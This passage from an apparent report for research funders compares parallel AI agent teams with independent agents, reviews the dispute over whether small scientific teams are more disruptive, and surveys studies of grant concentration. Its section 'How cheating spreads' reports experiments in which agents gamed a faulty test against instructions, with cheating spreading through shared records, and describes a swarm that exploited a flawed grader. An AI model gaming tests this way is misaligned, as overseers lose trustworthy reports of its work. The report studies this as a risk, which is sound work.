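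Their explanation concerns problems that agents solve in stages. Let Xᵢⱼ be the time agent i needs for stage j. If agents work independently, the problem is solved when the fastest one finishes every stage, at minᵢ Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ. If they share each completed stage, the team finishes at Σⱼ minᵢ Xᵢⱼ, which is never later. Suppose one agent needs 2 days for the first stage and 10 for the second, and another needs 10 and then 2. Each would take 12 days alone, but together they finish in 4. The allocation formula for rival attempts omits this gain because it treats each attempt as a single success or failure.

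The gain depends on agents still searching in different ways after they share. If ten agents all try the same next step, they are no faster than one. The gain also depends on agents being able to recognize progress. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks officially checked only at the end, two communicating agents solved 60.7 percent of tasks and two independent agents solved 62.4 percent, though Park and colleagues ran only a few trials. Teams also need enough resources. On two of the games, five agents splitting one agent's budget did worse than a single agent with all of it.

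Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested a compromise that a funder could copy, dividing 100 AI agents into ten teams of ten. They compared this with 100 individuals and with one team of 100, counting only the best result from each arrangement. The ten teams beat the 100 individuals on 10 of 12 tasks, which ranged from writing fast code to formalizing mathematics. They also beat the single large team by 8 to 30 percent on all four tasks where it was tested.

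A simple formula shows why several teams can beat one big team. When B agents are split into teams of size k, the best team scores roughly μₖ + σₖ√(2 ln(B/k)), where μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of scores for teams of that size. Collaboration raises the mean. On one task, single agents averaged 52.1 points and teams of ten averaged 79.0. Running several teams adds the second term, which is zero for one big team. The big team could still win if the mean kept rising with team size, but on all four tasks it fell between 64 and 100 agents. That drop is weak evidence because each large size had only one to five runs and the biggest teams used a message index that didn't list every post.

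Wang and colleagues also tried putting a manager in charge of each team of ten. On the three tasks they report, managed teams did worse than both unmanaged teams and independent agents. But the workers in managed teams could not hear from one another and often had to wait for the manager, so the experiment tests a communication bottleneck at least as much as central direction.

Other experiments suggest that light direction helps, especially in choosing where each agent starts. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave teams of nine Claude agents the open alignment problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. Each method's score was the share it recovered of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. All the agents could read a shared forum. In one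 team, each agent also received a different, deliberately vague starting direction. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, one was to use interpretability tools and another was to reweight the training data. This team improved faster and finished with a higher score, while the agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches. The study's best result was 97 percent of the gap, after 800 agent-hours. Two of the researchers had reached 23 percent after a week of tuning earlier methods.

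A later Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), did not find the same benefit. In the study, teams of five agents worked on reducing ten known failures in small models, such as deception and sycophancy. Giving the five agents different ideas from human researchers did not improve the results, and the breadth of the agents' ideas was unrelated to their scores. On sycophancy, 98 percent of proposed methods used the same published technique.

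Chen and colleagues told each agent to implement a specific human idea faithfully before changing it, whereas Wen and colleagues gave each agent only a general area. Wen and colleagues had found in development runs that supplying specific ideas in advance worked much worse than giving vague directions. The two studies also worked on different problems, and a team loses little by converging on a good method that is already in the literature. Sharing still seemed useful in the later study, where the agents closed 23 percent of the sycophancy gap with the forum and 17 percent without it, though that comparison rests on one run of each kind.

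Working separately did not by itself make AI agents diverse. In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025), almost half the findings from independent agents overlapped substantially, while the top 25 findings from connected agents contained no duplicates. Results were similar when He and colleagues ran the Mason and Watts task with 16 copies of one language model. A one-sentence instruction to choose their first location at random raised the agents' payoffs by more than three times the difference between the eight networks. These agents did significantly better on shorter-path networks only when given that instruction. Independent grantees differ from one another more than copies of a model do, though shared training makes grantees more alike.

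Sharing doesn't prevent duplicated work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents with shared notes that built the same two software features twice within 13 minutes, because neither reliably saw what the other was about to try. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), sharing alone made the agents' code faster in five of seven comparisons, while sharing combined with specialized roles gave the best result in all seven.

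### How cheating spreads

A connected group also passes on bad methods. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. When working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated, compared with 94 percent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the shared record.

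Rejecting the cheat only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record cheated too. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, and the rest did so 2 percent of the time.

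These rates depend heavily on the setup. Cheating was the only way to pass the faulty test, and most experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. None of the 3,055 agents working on the second problem in the large networks cheated.

Even so, Park and colleagues' teams succeeded through the same mechanism, in which agents adopt whatever scores well. The technology site tbreak describes a larger case, in which a swarm of agents had legitimately solved 37 problems when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Once the exploit was in the shared library, the swarm cleared the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes.

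Such an error would take longer to spread between separate groups, but so would warnings about it. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents held the cheating rate to 12 percent instead of 30. In smaller teams, 20 percent of agents cheated when the warning came before anyone had marked the cheat as accepted, and 82 percent when it came after. This is a reason for a mission team to have outsiders check a result before the whole team builds on it.

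### From short tasks to long programs

Because the experimenters assigned the conditions, these studies are much better evidence of cause and effect than comparisons between real programs. They show that early copying can destroy useful variety, and that shared progress can more than make up for the loss. A funder can't tell from them which effect will be larger over ten years.

In the puzzles and the agent tasks, copying takes almost no time or effort. One of Park and colleagues' teams spent 96 hours shrinking a program that recognizes handwritten digits, and three of its four agents adopted the fourth's design within ten minutes. A laboratory may need months to learn another's technique, and a scientist who has built a career on one approach won't abandon it quickly. Real mission teams may therefore keep more variety than fully connected players or agents do, and real grantees may share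 too slowly to build on one another's work at all. The agent tasks also leave out most of the work of integration, since each solution is a piece of code or a proof that another agent can copy whole.

The biggest difference between these experiments and hard research is that every player and most of the agents quickly learned how good a solution was. Park and colleagues point out that a real conceptual advance may change a measured result only slightly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research consists of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", where a group can't easily tell which result deserves copying. Wen and colleagues had a related problem when they tried one of their agents' best methods on a production-scale model. The method had recovered 78 percent of the gap on the small test models, but the improvement on the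 large one was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

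## Team size and disruption in publication data

Publication records cover decades of real research in almost every field, which the group experiments could not do. They rarely show who directed a project or what it cost, but they list its authors, so most large studies of how science is organized compare papers by team size. The best-known result is that small teams are more likely than large ones to send a field in a new direction. Some researchers now argue that this result comes largely from how disruption is measured, but people still repeat it as settled. When Dashun Wang, one of the researchers behind it, won a prize in November 2026, the Northwestern Innovation Institute's *Northwestern’s Dashun Wang Receives 2026 Lagrange Prize* listed it among his discoveries.

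### The 2019 study

In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans used more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 to try to separate two kinds of influential work that can have similar citation counts. For example, a 1987 paper that introduced a model called self-organized criticality has about as many citations as a 1995 paper on Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter that physicists had predicted in the 1920s. Later researchers mostly cite the criticality paper on its own, but nearly always cite the condensation paper together with Bose's and Einstein's original work.

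The *disruption index*, which Funk and Owen-Smith proposed in 2017, turns this difference into a number. For any given paper, N_F is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, N_B is the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and N_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. The score is

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

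A paper's disruption score runs from −1, for work that purely develops earlier ideas, to +1, for work that completely displaces them. If 6 later papers cite only the paper, 3 cite both the paper and its references, and 11 cite only its references, the score is (6 − 3)/20, or 0.15. The paper on self-organized criticality scores 0.86, and the paper on Bose–Einstein condensation scores −0.58.

Wu and colleagues found that disruption scores fell steadily as teams grew. As team size rose from one to 50, scores dropped by 70 percentile points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software projects. Among solo papers, 8.6 percent were in the most disruptive 5 percent, compared with 1.4 percent of papers with ten authors. Larger teams received more citations, and the gap in disruption between small and large teams was widest among the most-cited papers.

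Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist to test whether the pattern arises because more original people prefer small teams. Disruption still fell as that scientist's teams grew. They also controlled for year and topic, removed self-citations, and tried other versions of the disruption index. The pattern held in 90 percent of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science, which publish mainly at conferences, while the database covered only journals. AI alignment is close to computer science, so the missing conference papers matter for this report.

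Disruption scores mostly matched the judgments of twenty scholars who named disruptive and developing papers in their own fields. Papers that won their authors a Nobel Prize averaged 0.10, a score in the top 2 percent.

Some of the study's findings don't depend on the disruption index. Small teams cited older and less popular work, and their papers took longer to attract attention. Wu and colleagues also measured how unusual each paper's combinations of cited journals were. This kind of novelty rose slowly with team size up to about ten authors, then fell below the level for solo authors.

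They advised funders to support "a diversity of team sizes" and to investigate what small teams contribute, and they called both small and large teams essential. They also warned that funding small groups directly might not be enough. Among 477,702 papers that acknowledged money from five large government funders, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. Possible explanations are that reviewers are conservative, that applicants expect this and write safe proposals, or that small teams feel bound to the plan their funder approved. Grant portfolios normally fund small teams through such proposals, so a funder can't assume it would get the small-team advantage even if that advantage is real.

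### How longer reference lists lower the score

If the paper that scored 0.15 had reported the same research with a longer reference list, its score could have been negative. Suppose two of the six later papers that cited it alone also cite one of the added references, so they move from N_F to N_B. Other papers that cite the added references raise N_R from 11 to 31. The score becomes (4 − 5)/40, or −0.025, which changes the paper from mildly disruptive to mildly developmental.

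Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, argued that this happens across the whole literature. Scientists publish more papers each year and cite more in each one, so the total number of citations doubles about every 14 years. In the database they used, the average paper had 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. They rewrote the index as

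D = [(N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B)] / [1 + N_R / (N_F + N_B)]

The numerator lies between −1 and +1, but the denominator has no upper limit. Longer reference lists increase N_R, which moves the score toward zero. Larger teams write papers with longer reference lists, and teams have also grown over time, so a simple comparison would make large teams look less disruptive even if they weren't. The same problem affects a well-known 2023 claim that science as a whole has become less disruptive. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) describes the continuing dispute over that claim.

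In a second paper, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), Petersen and his coauthors compared two article formats in the journal PNAS, which began publishing some articles in a longer, online-only format in 2011. The longer articles averaged 57 references instead of 41, but had similar numbers of authors and citations. Their disruption scores were slightly closer to zero, and in a regression the longer reference lists explained the whole difference. Authors chose the format themselves, so the longer articles may also have differed in content, but the result is what the formula predicts.

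Petersen and colleagues estimated the effect of team size while holding references, citations and year constant. In 3 million papers from 1990 to 2009, going from one author to ten raised the disruption score by about 0.01, while going from five references to 50 lowered it by about 0.06. In a later analysis of 7.8 million articles, they estimated that articles with 25 authors scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than those with two, a difference they described as at the level of noise.

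They also objected to the use of percentiles. Most papers score very close to zero, so a tiny change in score can move a paper far up or down the ranking. In the 2019 study, review articles averaged −0.0009 and the research papers they covered averaged 0.0008. That gap of 0.0017, on a scale from −1 to +1, separates the 46th percentile from the 77th. A drop of 70 percentile points therefore sounds much larger than the underlying change in score.

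Famous examples can mislead in the same way. The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, with two authors and six references, has a disruption score of 0.96. The 2001 paper on the human genome, with more than 200 authors and 452 references, scores −0.017, which puts it in the bottom 6 percent. Petersen and colleagues point out that the papers come from such different eras that readers can learn little about teams by comparing them.

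### Whether small teams need more time

Lin, Li and Wu replied to Petersen in February 2025 with *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*. They argued that his result came from his *citation window*, the period after publication in which citations count toward the score. He had used five years, while the 2019 study, which Lingfei Wu had led, used every year available.

Lin and her coauthors reran Petersen's regression, with the same controls for references and citations, on papers from six different years. With a five-year window, they also found that larger teams were slightly more disruptive. With windows of ten years or more, the advantage of small teams reappeared. Because the papers in each window came from different years, they also compared two scores for the same 676,831 papers from 2005. Large teams scored higher after five years, but small teams scored higher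 after twenty. They attribute this to small teams more often producing "sleeping beauties", papers that few people notice until long after publication. If this is right, a funder that reviews projects after five years will tend to undervalue small teams.

Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to find out which analytical choices caused the disagreement. They ran 320 versions of the analysis on 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005, mostly in biology and medicine, for which they had complete reference data. The versions covered every combination of the choices on which the two sides differed. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 versions and significantly more disruptive in 38, while the other 60 showed no clear effect. The results depended most on whether the analysis compared papers by the same author, whether it controlled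 for citations, and which version of the disruption index it used.

They then dropped the versions they considered hard to defend, such as those with a five-year window or without a comparison of each author's own papers. Of the remaining 60, 58 showed a significant small-team advantage. But the advantage was tiny. Even in the version that most favored small teams, each additional author lowered the score by less than 2 percent of a standard deviation. On average, a team of two differed from a team of seven by about 5 percent of a standard deviation, whereas the most disruptive tenth of authors differed from the median author by at least 30 percent. A funder who cares about disruption would therefore gain much more from choosing the right people than the right team size. Leibel and Bornmann concluded that small and large teams contribute about equally.

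Half of the 60 versions controlled for the number of references and half did not, because it is unclear which approach is correct. If large teams cite more out of habit, or because more authors want to mention their own work, the analysis should remove the effect. But an author with a radically new idea may have little to cite. The 2005 paper that introduced the h-index, a popular measure of a scientist's record, had only six references. In that case, a short reference list would be part of what makes the work disruptive, and controlling for it would hide some of the real difference between large and small teams.

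### Comparing teams with equal reference lists

The most direct challenge is *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, October 2026). Huang and Xie analyzed 47 million papers with at least five references and one citation. The average disruption score fell steeply as reference lists grew to about 30 entries, then stayed near zero. About 85 percent of this fall remained when they shuffled citations at random, which removes any real information about disruption, so most of the fall is a product of the formula used to calculate the score.

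Huang and Xie then randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until every team size had the same distribution of reference-list lengths as single-author papers. Disruption scores had fallen with team size before this step, but afterwards they rose with team size for citation windows of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 30 years, and with no limit. Longer windows therefore did not restore the small-team advantage, although they had in Lin's regressions.

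Deleting references can overcorrect, however. If the deleted references were padding, deletion reverses the error in the worked example and returns the score from −0.025 to 0.15. If the paper built on the deleted work, later papers that cite both appear to cite only the new paper, and a developmental paper gets a disruptive score. Larger teams lose more references, so this error would raise their scores most. Huang and Xie describe the step as a diagnostic and do not claim that it measures a causal effect.

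They also proposed a *one-reference index*, which avoids deletion. It applies the same formula to a paper and each of its references separately, then averages the scores. An additional reference therefore adds one more score to the average instead of enlarging a single shared total. The average index rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors. The increase appears in all four broad fields they examined and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s.

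Huang and Xie tested the new index on six collections of papers that experts had recognized as breakthroughs. For each index, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen breakthrough scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary paper. This probability would be 0.5 for an index no better than chance and 1 for a perfect index.

| Collection | Papers tested | Standard index | One-reference index |
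|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computer science) | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Lasker Awards (biomedicine) | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| *Physical Review* milestones (physics) | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| *Science* Breakthroughs of the Year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

In the last two collections, the standard index usually ranked the breakthrough below the ordinary paper. The number of references alone gave values between 0.31 and 0.65, so it could not by itself produce the new index's results.

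Huang and Xie don't claim that adding authors makes research more disruptive, because larger teams may also have better equipment, different topics or stronger members. They also note that scores on the new index still vary with the number of references, mostly rising with it, and that experts may have picked papers for their influence, which isn't the same as disruption.

The study covers only publications, so it doesn't overturn the 2019 results for patents and software. The same bias could affect patents, which also cite earlier patents, but that would need to be tested. The software result was weaker from the start, because only 26,900 of 16 million GitHub projects had the links needed for a score, and 69 percent of those had the maximum score of 1. Wu and colleagues counted a link between two projects when a main contributor to one had copied code from the other, so a project's links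 are quite different from a paper's reference list.

### The reply to Huang and Xie

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Their main example is the condensation paper from the 2019 study. Another group had produced the first condensate from rubidium a few months earlier, and this paper extended the result to sodium, with a condensate more than a hundred times larger. They calculate that the paper scores −0.55 on the standard index and +0.61 on the one-reference index.

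The scores for individual references show why the two measures disagree. Compared with the rubidium paper, the sodium paper scores −0.59, because later researchers usually cite the two together. Compared with two earlier papers on ways of trapping atoms, it scores +0.89 and +0.96. The one-reference index gives every reference equal weight, so a long list of minor sources can outweigh the paper the work mainly built on.

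Lin and colleagues show that this follows partly from arithmetic. If a paper has N citations and one of its references has C, the pair's score is at least 1 − 2C/N. A paper with 1,000 citations therefore scores at least 0.8 against a reference with 100, even if everyone who cites the reference also cites the paper. Of 511 Nobel-winning papers, 107 scored negative on the standard index, and 106 of those scored positive on the new one.

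The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the validation figures. Famous papers usually have far more citations than most of their references, so they tend to score well on the one-reference index however they relate to earlier work. Larger teams' papers also attract more citations, which could explain part of the rise with team size. Huang and Xie's check on the number of references doesn't rule this out. Lin and colleagues found a related weakness when they ignored each score's sign and looked only at its size. The standard index's value for identifying Nobel papers then rose from 0.78 to 0.89. Some of the new index's lead may therefore come from identifying important papers of both kinds without distinguishing between them.

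The underlying disagreement is about what a paper must displace to count as disruptive. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, argue that the standard index mainly measures whether a paper replaces its most-cited reference, as light bulbs replaced candles. Huang and Xie's index instead averages over all of a paper's references. They also define a version that gives more weight to highly cited references, which would partly address the objection, but their main results use equal weights.

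The 2026 reply includes a new comparison of teams, based on 9.4 million articles. Among papers with 20, 30 or 40 references, those with several authors were more likely than solo papers to be in the most developmental 5 percent, especially when they had ten or more authors. Comparing papers with equally long reference lists is cleaner than deleting references. The comparison suggests that large teams produce more strongly developmental work, but it doesn't show the other half of the 2019 claim, that small teams produce more strongly disruptive work.

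The two sides also disagree about whether the standard index varies with the length of reference lists when team size is constant. Lin and colleagues find no consistent link, while Huang and Xie find that the index falls steeply in every group as the lists get longer. Petersen's regressions, which used a different database, support Huang and Xie's finding. *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, a 2023 overview of the literature, also warns that the number and fame of a paper's references can bias its score. The evidence for some bias in the standard index is therefore strong. It is much less clear that large teams are more disruptive, because that conclusion depends on random deletion or on an index with its own bias.

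### Flat and hierarchical teams

Two teams of the same size can divide their work differently. In *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) used 89,575 statements in which authors reported who did what on a paper. They counted people who conceived, designed, supervised or wrote up the research as leads, and people who mainly collected data, ran analyses or gave comments as support. They call the share of leads in a team its L-ratio, which is low in a hierarchical team and 1 in a flat team where everyone is a lead.

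Most papers carry no such statement, so Xu and colleagues trained a model to estimate the ratio for 16.4 million papers. Its estimates correlated at 0.66 with the reported values, which makes them useful for broad patterns but unreliable for any single team. Flatter teams produced more novel combinations of topics and less developmental work. Their papers had fewer citations in the first ten years and more after twenty. Support staff published more in flat teams, while leads published less. These patterns remained when the same person moved between different kinds of teams, although Xu and colleagues say the cause is still unclear.

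Only some of these findings depend on the disputed disruption index. The measure of developmental work is the same index with its sign reversed, so it has the same problems with reference lists. The results on novelty, productivity and long-term citations use other data and would hold even if the index were worthless.

*The golden cage of science* (2026) reports a related pattern using the prestige of a paper's first and last authors, who in many fields are the person who did most of the work and the head of the laboratory. Large teams were about as disruptive as small ones when these two authors had similar records, and even two-author teams lost their advantage when the records differed widely. The study used the disputed index but also tried several variants of it.

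It isn't obvious how far these findings apply to mission teams. An L-ratio measures how many people help to shape a paper, not how centrally the work is directed. A mission team's director could set a firm goal and still let most of the staff design their own parts. According to *Not Just Large* (2026), earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about hierarchy and innovation depending on how they defined leadership. Xu's definition includes management and coordination as well as ideas, so his results don't show which of these a director should share.

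### What author counts can say about mission teams

Author counts indicate even team size only roughly. LIGO's author list was far longer than its directed team, while a directed team of 50 might publish a series of papers with four authors each. A study that sorts papers by author count would classify that team as a small group. Author counts also don't show how concentrated the money was, which studies of grant size and productivity address separately.

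Mission teams mostly produce things other than papers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* describes the output of focused research organizations as "foundational infrastructure" for new fields. Suppose such a team spends five years building a dataset that 300 other groups then use. The publication record might show one paper by a large team, with a long reference list and an unremarkable disruption score, and 300 papers by smaller teams, a few of them highly disruptive. Anyone comparing scores by team size would conclude that the small teams had done the important work, even though that work depended on the dataset.

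Publication data also leave out most failures, because a project that produces nothing leaves no paper. Some published work is left out too. Huang and Xie excluded uncited papers, which removed 39 percent of solo papers but only 14.5 percent of those with ten or more authors. A funder therefore can't use the data to estimate the chance that an attempt of a given size will succeed, which is the number it most needs.

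These studies also compare individual papers, while a funder has to compare budgets. If Huang and Xie are right, a ten-author paper scores somewhat higher than a solo paper, but it might take ten times as much labor. For the same money, several solo papers could well do more to change a field, unless the work can't be done on a small scale. Authors also divide their time among projects, so a paper's cost is hard to estimate from its author list.

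A funder with a hard research goal usually cares more about reaching it than about disruption. Physicists made a Bose–Einstein condensate seventy years after it was predicted, and the paper reporting one made of sodium atoms has one of the lowest disruption scores in the literature. The human genome paper also scores below zero. A mission team that reaches its goal will often look developmental on this measure, because later researchers will also cite the earlier work by others that set the goal. Even if small teams are more disruptive, that favors a grant portfolio mainly when reaching the goal depends on an idea that nobody has had yet.

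## Studies of concentrated and spread funding

Grant agencies record whom they paid and how much, so funding studies can estimate whether ten small grants produce more than one large one, a comparison that can't be estimated from author lists. These studies measure how concentrated funding is, which is separate from whether the research is centrally directed.

### The 2019 review

*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviews 92 publications, selected from 3,567 search results, about concentrating money on individuals and groups. Only 24 of them tested how the amount of funding relates to research performance. Nineteen of those studied grant size, and 17 of the 19 found that larger grants had a negative effect, no effect or diminishing returns, meaning that each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The other two found better results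 with larger grants but did not check for diminishing returns.

The count of 17 combines findings with different consequences for a funder. If larger grants have no effect, the funder should cut them. If returns diminish, larger grants still produce more in total, and the funder has to find the size at which the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Jeremy Berg studied 2,938 grants from one NIH institute and found that output rose only modestly once a laboratory had more than about $250,000 to $300,000 a year, and fell above about $750,000. At another NIH institute, Doyle and colleagues found diminishing returns above about $4.5 million for a whole grant. Over five years, that is $900,000 a year, which is fairly close to Berg's $750,000.

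One reviewed study examined 165 projects that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded with economic stimulus money in 2009, in addition to the 458 that had cleared its normal cutoff. The extra projects had smaller grants (a median of $1.03 million, versus $1.87 million) but earned about as many citations per million dollars, so moving money to proposals that reviewers had ranked lower seems to have lost little citation impact. Another study covered South Africa, where the national research foundation gave well-funded chairs to selected professors. Each additional paper from these professors cost 22 times as much as one from similar researchers without a chair.

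The rest of the evidence is weaker. Ten of the 24 studies report simple correlations with no controls, and most of the literature covers North America and biomedicine. Nearly all the studies measure performance by papers, citations or journal prestige. Aagaard and colleagues think these measures may understate the benefits of spreading money, because citations tend to undervalue novel work.

Advocates of concentration argue that some research needs a critical mass of people and equipment, and that fewer grants mean less paperwork. Hicks and Katz also think funders spread money too evenly, because a few scientists produce a large share of the important results. The critical mass seems to be small. Bloch, Schneider and Sinkjær (2016), in *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants*, put it at about five to eight people in a research group, with no conclusive evidence of economies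 of scale.

Most of the 92 publications favor spreading money. Their main arguments are that more grants mean more independent experiments, that reviewers are poor at spotting the best proposals, and that small grants keep young scientists in research. Some add that leaders of very large groups spend nearly all their time on administration. An older argument, which resembles the soft budget constraint, is that large units tend to perpetuate themselves, making it harder for a funder to change its priorities.

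NIH has recently shifted toward fewer, larger awards. NIH (2026) reports that it made 8,161 new or renewed project grants in fiscal 2025, a fifth fewer than the year before, although applications rose by 13 percent. The average project grant grew by 8.9 percent to about $675,000, while the success rate for applications fell from 18.5 to 13.0 percent. Low success rates may change what researchers propose. Alberts and colleagues, quoted in the 2019 review, wrote that such a system favors people who can guarantee results.

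Funding can also become concentrated without central planning. Madsen and Aagaard (2020), in *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics*, found that a small elite received a disproportionate share of Danish grants. They attribute this partly to funders that had similar priorities and did not coordinate. The funding was therefore probably less varied than the number of funders would suggest.

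### Grant size in Canada

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 researchers who won grants from Canada's natural sciences council in 2002. They compared the size of each researcher's grant with the papers the researcher published over four years and the citations those papers received. Their model was I = aF^b, where I is impact, F is the grant, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. When b is below 1, doubling the grant less than doubles the impact.

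In the model, splitting a fixed budget equally among n similar researchers multiplies total impact by n^(1 − b). Two half-size grants bring 18 percent more citations than one full-size grant if b = 0.76, and 9 percent fewer if b = 1.14. The table gives the estimates of b, with an asterisk where the value is significantly below 1.

| Measure of impact | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
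|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.40* | 0.84 | 0.39* |
| Citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations of the best paper | 0.57* | 0.79 | 0.58* |
| Number of highly cited papers | 0.22* | 0.22* | 0.43* |

Seven of the 12 estimates clearly indicate diminishing returns. The other five, including all three for total citations, are compatible with constant returns, where grant size would not affect impact per dollar. When Fortin and Currie left out the smallest grants in two fields, the estimates for papers rose to 0.98 in animal biology and 1.12 in chemistry. None of the 12 estimates is significantly above 1, so they do not support concentrating money to increase these measures.

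Grant size explained at most 28 percent of the differences in impact between researchers, and often much less. The unexplained variation gives a funder a second reason to spread its money. A researcher with twice the average grant could expect her most cited paper to get 58 percent more citations than that of a researcher with an average grant. But the same money pays for two researchers with average grants, and her most cited paper got 14 percent fewer citations on average than the pair's most cited paper. The pair also produced 20 percent more papers that were highly cited.

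Funding a second researcher is worth less if the funder can tell beforehand who will do better. Fortin and Currie found no sign that the Canadian council could, since researchers whose grants grew did not go on to have more impact. But in their data, a researcher's past impact was the best predictor of later impact, so the council did have some basis for predicting. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) also calls past performance a good predictor, and gives this as one argument for funding fewer people more generously.

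Judging grants by impact per dollar is also a problem because the study counted all of a researcher's papers, whoever paid for them. Suppose every researcher would publish four papers without the grant, and each $10,000 pays for one more. Researchers with $20,000 publish six papers and those with $40,000 publish eight. The larger grant then shows a third fewer papers per dollar, and b comes out at about 0.4, even though every extra $10,000 still pays for one more paper. Moving money between these researchers would not change their total output.

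Two facts limit this objection. For many Canadian scientists, the council is the main or only source of operating money, so they might publish very little without a grant. The comparison over time also avoids the problem because it tracks the same person's output as their grant changes, and it showed no significant relationship between the two in any of the three fields. For a scientist who already has a grant of this kind, more money seems to produce few extra papers.

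### New topics in Japan

Citations take years to accumulate, and a funder may care more about whether its grants start something new. In *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023) tried to measure this for 182,810 grants in life science and medicine that began between 1991 and 2013. They used the subject terms that curators attach to each paper in PubMed, the US database of biomedical literature.

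To find terms that were emerging in a given year, the researchers counted each term's appearances over four years, from the year before to two years after, and calculated what share fell in the last two. A term in steady use scores 0.5. One that appears 10 times in each of the first two years and 40 times in each of the next two scores 0.8. They called the top-scoring 5 percent of terms each year "emerging keywords". A keyword was highly successful if, ten years later, it appeared at least ten times as often and more than 100 times in total. "Apoptosis", a form of programmed cell death, was one of these in 1991, eleven years before work on the subject won a Nobel Prize.

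Researchers with larger grants used more emerging keywords. The total number of these keywords rose in proportion to spending for grants of up to 5 million yen, about $45,000 at typical exchange rates of the period, but more slowly than spending for larger grants. The average number of highly successful keywords per researcher fell for grants above 50 million yen. Ohniwa and colleagues also ranked types of grant by keywords per yen, counting each highly successful keyword 100 times extra. Grants of the top five types each totaled less than 5 million yen over about three years, and they did not go only to people with excellent records.

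The Canadian study's accounting problem is worse in the Japanese ranking, which divides everything a lead investigator published in six years by the size of one grant. Japanese grants do not pay the lead investigator's salary, so someone with a permanent post and a tiny grant will look very efficient. The study also leaves out papers by other project members unless the lead investigator is an author, which understates the output of large grants with several groups. Ohniwa and colleagues acknowledge this second bias and call it crucial for future work.

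One result favors large awards. For most types of grant, the number of highly successful keywords that researchers used peaked in the first three years and fell in the next three. The number kept rising under grants for centers of excellence, which paid more than 1 billion yen per project and were one of only two exceptions. This may mean that most grantees soon used up the good ideas they applied with, while the centers kept finding new ones. But the centers also had far more money and stronger researchers to begin with, so the pattern doesn't show that size was the cause.

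### Coordination costs between institutions

Groups at different institutions must spend time and effort coordinating when a funder asks them to work on the same result. Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, studied 491 collaborations funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects with more universities produced fewer outcomes, such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students.

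They then tested whether coordination explained the difference. Projects did better when investigators divided responsibility for tasks and shared knowledge with one another, and investigators on projects with more universities did less of both. This lack of coordination accounted statistically for the poorer results. The finding suggests that distance is harmful mainly because people at different universities coordinate less than colleagues in one building would. If so, a directed program could recover some of the loss by paying for managers, shared tools and regular visits. The study can't rule out that harder projects needed more universities and would have produced less anyway.

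An earlier study, *Coordination and Success in Multidisciplinary Scientific Collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2003), tried to separate the effect of distance from that of mixing disciplines. Having investigators at several universities was a bigger problem than having several disciplines. Meeting in person helped somewhat but did not remove the difficulty of working across universities. This means that a mission team can hire a mathematician, a biologist and an engineer without much penalty, but contracting the same three people at three universities is likely to slow them down.

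Separate institutions may be better at choosing what to work on. Mors and colleagues report that dispersed research teams tend to select projects with more potential but find it harder to abandon failing ones. Funders can usually drop a single grant more easily than a large center, but that advantage may disappear when partners at several institutions must all agree to stop.

### Replication in centralized communities

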